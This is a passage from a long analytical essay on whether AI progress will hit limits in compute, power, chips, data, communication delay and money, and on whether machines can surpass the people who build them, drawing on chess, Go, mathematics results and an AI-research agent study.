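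Chips running at 20 per cent of their peak could do at most five times as much work. The real gain would be smaller because, as Dettmers points out, much of the waste is time processors spend waiting for data. The percentage also depends on what counts as the peak. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, reports that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. At their peak 16-bit rate, the chips could have done about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. They did 4 × 10²⁵, or 40 per cent. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak, so a run can get faster while its percentage falls.

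Better use of chips is also a one-time gain. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so a fivefold improvement in chip use would sustain that growth for one year. Fu lists 4-bit training among the improvements still to come, whereas Dettmers lists 4-bit numbers among those already used up. Both are right, because manufacturers built 4-bit support into chips before developers had made full use of it.

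Good evidence supports Fu's point about the lag. Nvidia's chief executive, quoted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Buyers had already spent billions of dollars on these chips in the last quarter of 2024, but OpenAI didn't release the model until September 2026, nearly two years later.

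Astra is much better than the models of December 2025, but that doesn't refute Dettmers's claim about chips, because a developer can build a better model by buying more of the same chips or by improving the software. The improvement does count against his separate suggestion that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in AI progress.

### Have chips stopped improving?

Price-performance data are a more direct test of the claim. Epoch AI calculated that the peak performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49 per cent a year after inflation between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 from 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so it provides 37 times as much performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also growth of about 49 per cent a year.

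Shorter numbers don't fully explain these gains. Epoch multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher. Some of the gain from shorter numbers may remain after this correction, because halving the length more than halves the energy of a multiplication.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids this problem by counting only 32-bit performance. Steven Ponce, who plotted the series, found that the best available chip gave about 100 times more performance per dollar in 2022 than in 2008. Ponce puts the steepest rise after 2017, when Dettmers says the gains were about to end. However, the best chip of 2022 in this series was a gaming card, so its price is a poor guide to what a data centre pays.

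Dettmers would have looked right in mid-2024, because performance per dollar had grown by only 6 per cent a year since the start of 2023. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. When progress comes in jumps like this, it can easily seem to have ended between two generations of chips.

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 result in *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running collection of its findings. Each unit of peak performance therefore delivered nearly 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier. This is evidence against an objection Dettmers could still raise, that Epoch measures peak performance, which is useless if memory can't keep up. However, some of the gain may come from better racks, which Dettmers expected to help for another year or two.

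Chips shipped in 2026 don't yet show whether performance per dollar will stop rising. The total computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google doubled between the second-quarter and third-quarter shipments. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, so the average chip became about a fifth more powerful, but these figures don't include cost. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. The claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 is wrong, but Rubin and its successors will determine whether it stops rising. Dettmers's deadline of one to two years falls between December 2026 and December 2027.

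Dettmers made a similar forecast earlier, writing in an online forum that computing would hit hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years". He thought two further orders of magnitude of capability were realistic and called anything beyond that wishful thinking. The forecast dates from about 2020, since he mentions having written about the subject five years earlier, apparently in his July 2015 blog post on the brain and deep learning. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known large model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ according to Epoch AI, an increase of 3.2 orders of magnitude. Dettmers could dispute the comparison because he was forecasting capability, which has no agreed unit, but the boundaries he expected did not stop training runs from growing.

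### Five practical limits

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four bottlenecks would allow by then, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and it exceeds GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. The study did not consider whether anyone would pay for such a run, so money is a fifth limit.

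The last column below shows when training runs would enter and leave each range if they grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's size in mid-2025.

| Bottleneck | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | When the trend gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2027 to 2029 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2027 to 2030 |
| Chip manufacture | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2028 to 2031 |
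| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2028 to 2033 |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2030 to 2033 |

The ranges for power and chips assume supplies that will not exist until 2030, so a trend that reaches one of these ranges in 2027 could run into a shortage earlier than the table suggests.

### Electric power

Epoch based its estimate of power demand on Llama 3.1. Including cooling and other equipment, each of the model's 16,000 chips needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, the use of 8-bit numbers to halve the energy they needed, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts, which few power stations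 produce.

Epoch expected the capacity of US data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company could devote about a quarter of that, or 8 gigawatts, to one training run, which is slightly more than the run needs.

For power, time is a bigger obstacle than cost. Epoch estimated that the power infrastructure costs about 40 per cent as much as the chips, which a company that can afford the chips could probably pay. But new gas or solar plants take three to five years to complete once a company decides to build them, and a data centre also needs a connection to the grid or a gas pipeline. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in late 2025 that he might have chips in stock that he couldn't plug in. Tunguz also quotes the head of Google's parent company, who named power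 and land among the constraints that kept him up at night.

Construction has nevertheless been fast. The largest site in Epoch AI's summary of its research has about 1.1 gigawatts, 40 times the power Llama 3.1 needed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would reach 6 gigawatts in about two more years, well before 2030.

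Analysts agree less about how many projects will finish on time. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due to open in the US in 2026 were under construction. Analysts at SemiAnalysis say this estimate is badly wrong because it starts from far too small a total, though they also describe a site that a missing gas pipeline has delayed to 2029. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts under construction and expected 50 to open in 2027. Even if many of these are outside the US, that is far faster than Epoch assumed in 2024. SemiAnalysis considers the openings planned for 2027 largely secure and those for 2028 less so. It names a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk to US construction.

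### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a processor made on one of the most advanced production lines, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins them closely enough to exchange data quickly. Few companies can supply any of these, and a shortage of any one limits how many finished chips can be made. In 2024, packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. Epoch estimated that manufacturers could still expand enough by 2030 to provide the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

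Since then, the shortage has spread to the processors themselves. SemiAnalysis wrote that the large cloud companies would spend more in 2026 if they could get the chips. It named the 3-nanometre production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors, as one of the biggest constraints, along with memory. Tunguz also quotes Intel's chief executive, who said in February 2026 that he expected "no relief until 2028".

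A shortage of chips slows the growth of computing power but doesn't stop it. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computing power used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and it can't grow faster than the chip supply forever.

A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while if the developer takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold that year and the world's about threefold. If those rates continued, a group of developers that started with a quarter of the total and grew as fast as OpenAI would have all of it in about five years. If the world's growth slowed to 2.5-fold a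 year, it would take about three. Google and Meta won't give up their chips, so the leading developers will probably have to slow down sooner than that. Their computing would then grow only as fast as the world's. At 2.5-fold a year, that is about 0.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.7 for recent training runs.

AI companies also need chips to serve users, which leaves fewer for training. Epoch AI estimates that inference uses roughly a third of AI's electricity, while training and experiments use the rest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company with too few chips may have to choose between turning customers away and training a smaller model.

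### Data and delay

Larger models need more training text. A common rule, based on work at DeepMind in 2022, is to train on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) for each adjustable number in the model. Training takes about six FLOP per adjustable number for each token. Under this rule, a model trained on D tokens has about D/20 adjustable numbers, so training it takes about 6 × D/20 × D, or 0.3D², FLOP. Because D is squared, a hundredfold increase in compute needs only a tenfold increase in data.

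By this rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch put the indexed web at 500 trillion words, or somewhat under 700 trillion tokens, and a lot of that is junk. Images, video and audio could perhaps triple the supply. Epoch's estimate ranged from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, this fiftyfold range produces the very wide range of training runs in the table. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post that expects less from other kinds of data, predicts that natural text will run out between about 2027 and 2029.

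Developers can also generate data. Dettmers and his colleagues did this for a coding agent that they released in January 2026. They picked a function at random from a working program and told a model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it, though often there wasn't. The model searched for the bug and usually found something worth improving. With 51 types of bug to suggest, a program with 1,000 functions yields 51,000 training examples. The agent trained on such examples did as well as the model that produced them, and better on private code that the other model had never seen. Data is therefore less of a limit in programming than in robotics, where somebody has to move a real machine to collect it.

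Communication delay would be harder to get around because training has to happen in order. In each training step, data passes through the model's layers in sequence, then corrections pass back through them, and the next step can't begin until the model has changed. Suppose a run needs ten million steps and the model has 200 layers, so that each step has 400 stages, 200 in each direction. If signals between chips add a thousandth of a second to each stage, the run takes at least 46 days, no matter how many chips the developer buys. With ten times as many steps, it takes at least 15 months.

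Developers can reduce the number of steps by processing more text in each, but beyond a certain amount the extra text teaches the model very little. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph found in a 2024 paper that runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient on the hardware of the time because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. They estimated that delay would block further growth at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. If the trend in the table continues, training runs would reach the first figure in late 2027 and the second in about 2032.

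This is the best support for Dettmers's argument, and the first date is close to his deadline. But an inefficient run is still possible, and better connections between chips would raise the threshold.

### Money

The largest cloud companies spent about $437 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* forecasts $716 billion in 2026 and cites Wall Street estimates of more than $850 billion for 2027. Growth would then slow from 64 per cent in 2026 to about 19 per cent in 2027. But analysts may be too cautious again. SemiAnalysis reports that they had to roughly double their 2026 estimate for Google. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

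Spending can't rise this fast for long. Ten times the 2026 total would be about $7 trillion a year, more than a fifth of what the US economy produces. Even that much spending would add only one more order of magnitude of computing. After that, computing would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper. If each dollar bought 49 per cent more computing every year, growth would be 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, about a quarter of the recent pace. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029, so that progress comparable to the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

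The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that *reinforcement learning*, a recent source of AI progress, is becoming too expensive. In this method, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord studied charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first model trained to reason at length. He concluded that a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores about as much as giving the model a hundred times more computing power to think about each question. He estimated that an improvement as large as the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

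Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started with so little. Suppose that ordinary training costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $1 million. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total only from $101 million to $110 million. The next tenfold increase raises it to $200 million, and the one after that to $1.1 billion. Ord argues that leading developers have reached the point where further tenfold increases are expensive.

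Ord's estimate depends heavily on results from one early model, and costs have fallen since. Reinforcement learning spends most of its computing on generating attempts, so a model that is cheaper to run is also cheaper to train this way. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Much of that fall probably comes from small models catching up with older large ones, and it won't apply in full to the best models. Dettmers's coding agent also did without reinforcement learning. Its basic version cost $500 to train and beat the previous best open-source method, though it learned from a stronger model's attempts rather than its own. Ord is probably right that the cheap early gains are over, but whether later gains are affordable depends on whether costs keep falling, which his charts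 can't show.

### Which limit comes first?

The likeliest order, judging by the evidence of late 2026, is:

1. **Chips and memory**, which already hold growth below what buyers would pay for and may do so until 2028.
2. **Electric power**, including grid connections and permits, which could become the tighter limit from 2028.
3. **Money**, probably between 2027 and 2030.
4. **Training data**, from about 2028 for natural text, and later or never where developers can generate their own.
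5. **Communication delay**, which may waste computing from about 2027 but probably won't block growth before the 2030s.

Any prediction of whether power or chips will run short first is little better than a guess. Epoch expected power to run short first. SemiAnalysis declared a silicon shortage in 2026, then wrote in October that the shortage "could move to chips", which implies that data centres were the main constraint at the time. The two also affect each other, since every new power station increases the demand for chips.

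Funding is the hardest limit to rank because it depends on what investors believe. A factory shortage develops over years, but a company can cancel orders within weeks if its lenders lose confidence, so a financial panic could make funding the most immediate limit at any time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes continued growth to 2030 as feasible and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

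Chips, power and money will most likely all matter before communication delay does. Where data falls in that order is less certain, because Epoch's estimate for it spans more than three orders of magnitude. Shortages of chips and power would probably slow the growth of computing power to two- or threefold a year, and a limit on spending could slow it to about 1.5-fold. Growth would stop by the end of 2027, as Dettmers's deadline implies, only if buyers cut their orders sharply, even though most of the data centres due that year are already under construction.

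## Can people build machines that outthink them?

If no machine could become cleverer than the people who made it, more computing power would achieve little. The argument from finite minds depends on a limit like this, and people have given three reasons to believe in one. The oldest concerns what a designer can put into a program, and another concerns what a model can learn from human writing. The third is a mathematical proof that a group of cognitive scientists added in 2024.

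### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She thought it couldn't originate anything and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On that view, a chess program can't play better chess than its programmer.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered that machines often surprised him. He blamed the objection that they can't on the mistaken idea that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. The rules of chess determine how a perfect game would end, for example, but someone who writes them down doesn't know the result. Turing expected critics to credit the surprise to his own imagination, so he also proposed a machine that would learn as a child does. He wrote that its teacher would often know very little about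 what was going on inside it.

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM built a program that learned to play checkers. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached using a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. Looking ahead gave a more reliable score than evaluating the current position alone, so the program kept adjusting the weights to bring its immediate scores closer to its look-ahead scores. Samuel reported in 1959 that the program could learn to play better than he did in eight to ten hours of play.

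DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took the same idea much further in 2017. Its designers gave it the rules of Go but no human games, so it began by playing random moves against itself. Before each move, a neural network suggested candidates and a search tested them in 1,600 simulated continuations. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves that had done best in the search, which gave the next search a better starting point. None of the designers could have beaten the champion Lee Sedol, but after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the program that had defeated him in 2016.

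In a sense, both programs did only what people had ordered, which was to try moves and learn from the results. Nobody needs to be good at Go to give that order. Samuel's program had already beaten him when he wrote in 1960 that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmer's intentions. Lovelace may still be right about who sets the goal, but a designer's skill doesn't limit the skill of a program that can search and learn.

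### Can a model beat the people it imitates?

Language models start out differently, by imitating people. Training adjusts the model to predict the next word of a human text. If 70 per cent of authors would answer a question one way and 30 per cent another way, the model learns to give the two answers in those proportions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out what this means for an ideal imitator, one that reproduces its authors' mixture of answers exactly. If every author is equally likely to have answered each question, then:

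**expected score of an ideal imitator = average of its authors' expected scores**

An average can't be higher than the largest number that goes into it, so the imitator can't beat its best author.

A model can get past this ceiling if it stops reproducing the mixture. Language models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how often they pick unlikely answers. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each answer as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely answer, which amounts to a majority vote among those people.

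Suppose one author knows everything about geography and another knows everything about history, and each guesses at random among ten options on the other's subject. On a quiz split evenly between the two subjects, each would score 55 per cent on average. An ideal imitator of the two, weighting them equally, would also average 55 per cent if it sampled its answers. But on every question it gives the right answer a probability of 55 per cent and each wrong answer only 5 per cent, so it would score 100 per cent if it always picked the most likely answer.

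Voting reduces accuracy when most people share a mistake. If 60 per cent of writers believe the same falsehood and the rest know the truth, a model that imitates them perfectly is right 40 per cent of the time, and a model that always picks the most common answer is never right.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three small language models on games that people had played on the website Lichess in 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, who are beginners, and the other two had caps of 1300 and 1500. The models learned from the written moves and results alone, without the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its easier settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

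At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage should take about 95 per cent of the points in a match, so the model capped at 1000 would have easily beaten any of the beginners it learned from. The model capped at 1500 played no better than the best players in its data.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions in which a bad move loses the game. Weak players blunder in different ways, and a vote cancels the blunders out. Zhang and colleagues found that players in the same position chose more similar moves as the cap rose, which they think left the strongest model with too few individual errors to cancel. They also warn that removing errors this way doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Voting can bring a model up to the combined knowledge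 of the people whose writing it learned from, but going further requires information that their writing doesn't contain.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning can supply that information, because the reward for a correct answer comes from a checker. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can learn to solve it regularly, even if no person has written that solution down. But the model must succeed at least once, because if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce.

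People can train a machine to solve problems they can't solve themselves, as long as they can recognise a solution, which is often much easier. For example, someone who couldn't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute. Go has the same advantage, since the rules determine who has won.

In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three former winners marked its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Many people had expected language models to improve slowly at advanced mathematics, where a proof can run to several pages and takes an expert to mark. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had said that nobody could hire enough people to grade such proofs for training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold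 hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of the year at under 20 per cent. OpenAI said it had used general reinforcement learning and hadn't trained the model specifically for the Olympiad. The model still scored below the best students, several of whom got full marks.

### A proof that learning can't work

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that what developers build in the meantime will be "decoys".

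They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as needed of situations and what people do in them, all free of errors and bias. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. Ingenia only has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that does noticeably better than chance at picking things a person might do.

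The theorem is that this task is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe none exists. With the known methods, the time needed can multiply with each addition to the problem. If every extra bit doubled the time, a problem of 300 bits would take about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

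The proof shows that Ingenia's learning method could solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, we are given strings of bits, each labelled "yes" or "no", and are guaranteed that either a short program can predict every label or no short program can do appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. A learning method like Ingenia's would make this easy, because we could run it on the labelled strings and check whether the program it produces beats a coin toss. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, so Ingenia's method can't be fast.

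Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this argument. The strings in Hirahara's problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, whereas Ingenia needs a method that only has to work on human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on arbitrary strings of bits, just as people can learn French without being able to break every possible code. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

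Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that computers can already learn. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no computer can practically learn to label those photographs, a task neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

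One possible reply is that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard patterns. People can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including encryption methods whose results look random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy answers that such procedures are much easier to learn when the learner sees the intermediate steps. A learner who doesn't see the key will fail, but so would any human observer, however intelligent. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn even for methods with built-in assumptions that suit it. Image networks, for instance, assume that neighbouring pixels are related.

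Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning from data *will* produce human-like AI. All that remains of the theorem is a fair warning that something possible in principle can still take far too long. Even a sound version of the theorem would limit only attempts to imitate people. AlphaGo Zero learned nothing from people's games and still became far stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, so a machine could outthink people without thinking or behaving as they do.

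Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a different argument for impossibility, that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. This too would be a stronger objection to copying a person than to surpassing one. They also dismiss rising test scores, because the answers may have leaked into the models' training data and developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Testing models on problems that no human has solved is a good way to address that worry, since no solution could have leaked.

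### Problems that nobody had solved

AI systems had produced some results on open mathematical problems before 2026, but that year they began to solve much more prominent ones. In May, OpenAI published a model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the 2026 results, including the disproof, as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. The results don't show how often it can. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* objected that OpenAI had admitted failing on other major problems but hadn't disclosed how many. It called for a fixed list of problems on which every failure would count.

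On 1 September, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test made of 68 unsolved problems posed by Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still unsolved in his catalogue of Erdős's problems. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They have no internet access and get one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours.

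According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. One of these, the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. Repeated doubling from 1 gives such a set: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any other such set of the same size could be smaller than the doubling set's by no more than some fixed factor. Astra disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts.

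The extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000, and 172 attempts at the remaining problems solved none of them. Requiring Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. The disproof of the distance conjecture took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because nobody had translated an earlier result it used into Lean.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased, unnamed model. They form 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about one in eleven. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt.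 By the end of the month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them in this release.

The manuscripts include some extraordinary claims. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, one is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another is a claimed partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that a person edited the text of the Riemann result for readability, a departure from OpenAI's standard procedure.

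Checking of OpenAI's proofs has only begun. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results have versions in Lean. An independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release hasn't endorsed the results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the panel described publication as the start of a process because people still need time to understand the work.

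A Lean check settles whether a proof follows from its assumptions. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original question and judge whether the result matters. Somebody also has to check that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions that others had already published.

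Epoch AI's five solutions are the best evidence because they avoid most of these problems. Bloom chose the questions in advance, a computer checked the proofs, and nobody knew of any earlier solution. OpenAI's release is much larger but less certain. Even if every result without a Lean version were wrong, about 150 of the 372 groups would remain, assuming one main result in each. That would still be far more than a model could produce by repeating what its developers knew.

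People hadn't solved those problems either, so the many failures don't show that the models are worse than people. In mathematics, a model can go beyond its human sources. But people had posed all of these problems and decided that they were worth solving.

### Where human judgment is still ahead

Research usually involves choosing what to test and deciding what would count as an answer, and no program can grade those choices. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well AI does this kind of work. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. One asked how far developers can control a language model's personality traits, and the other asked how a model that works on tables of data can detect that its data has changed in character. For each question, the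 agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

They gave the paper on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the paper on changing data 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Poor engineering did not cause the rejections. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every fault in their computing environment, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted they would get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents also reviewed the literature well, and their first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with.

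But the agents gave up on those ideas after quick tests on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

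The agents also had plenty of warning from a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to design better experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work, which may have biased them, but the agents' work was bad enough that some bias wouldn't change the result. Two papers are still a very small sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long people will keep this advantage.

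The contrast with mathematics is probably due to the speed of feedback. A model can practise on thousands of proofs and learn from a computer within minutes whether each one works. Experts may take months to decide whether a piece of research was worth doing, which is far too slow for training. This limit comes from the training method, and a good enough automatic reviewer would remove it.

The AI reviewers in the experiment might be a start, though they tended to list serious and trivial faults as if they mattered equally. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell how good these reviewers were, because both papers deserved to be rejected, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

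## Are new ideas getting harder to find, and can AI make up for it?

Even an AI smarter than the people who built it would need new ideas to improve further, and those may be getting harder to find. Researchers tend to try the easiest promising ideas first, so the remaining problems get harder with each success. Each success also adds to what newcomers must learn before they can contribute. Both effects could slow progress so much that it would hardly matter where the ultimate limit lies, though neither sets a limit at a particular level.

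### Moore's law took eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared how fast technologies improve with how much effort people put into improving them. Their measure is:

**research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers**

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. It is the number of such workers the whole budget could have hired, including the part spent on equipment. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed effective number of researchers could improve a technology by the same percentage every year.

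Research productivity fell steeply for Moore's law. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, while research effort grew 18-fold. Each unit of effort therefore produced an eighteenth as much growth at the end as at the start, a fall of 6.8 per cent a year. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold over the period.

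Research productivity also fell in almost every other area studied. It fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has slowed slightly.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, objects that exponential growth is an odd thing to expect. After 25 doublings of chip density, the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many transistors as the first did. Researchers who achieve that with 18 times the effort have hardly become less productive in the ordinary sense. Bloom and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they say a more accurate title would ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for AI because forecasts usually assume that effective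 compute will keep multiplying by the same factor each year.

Ideas for better chips were already getting harder to find in 1975, but Moore's law continued because the industry kept adding researchers.

AI has also relied on growing effort, and that effort has grown far faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would employ nearly everyone on Earth after 13 years. Long before then, further growth in effort would have to come from something other than hiring.

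### The burden of knowledge

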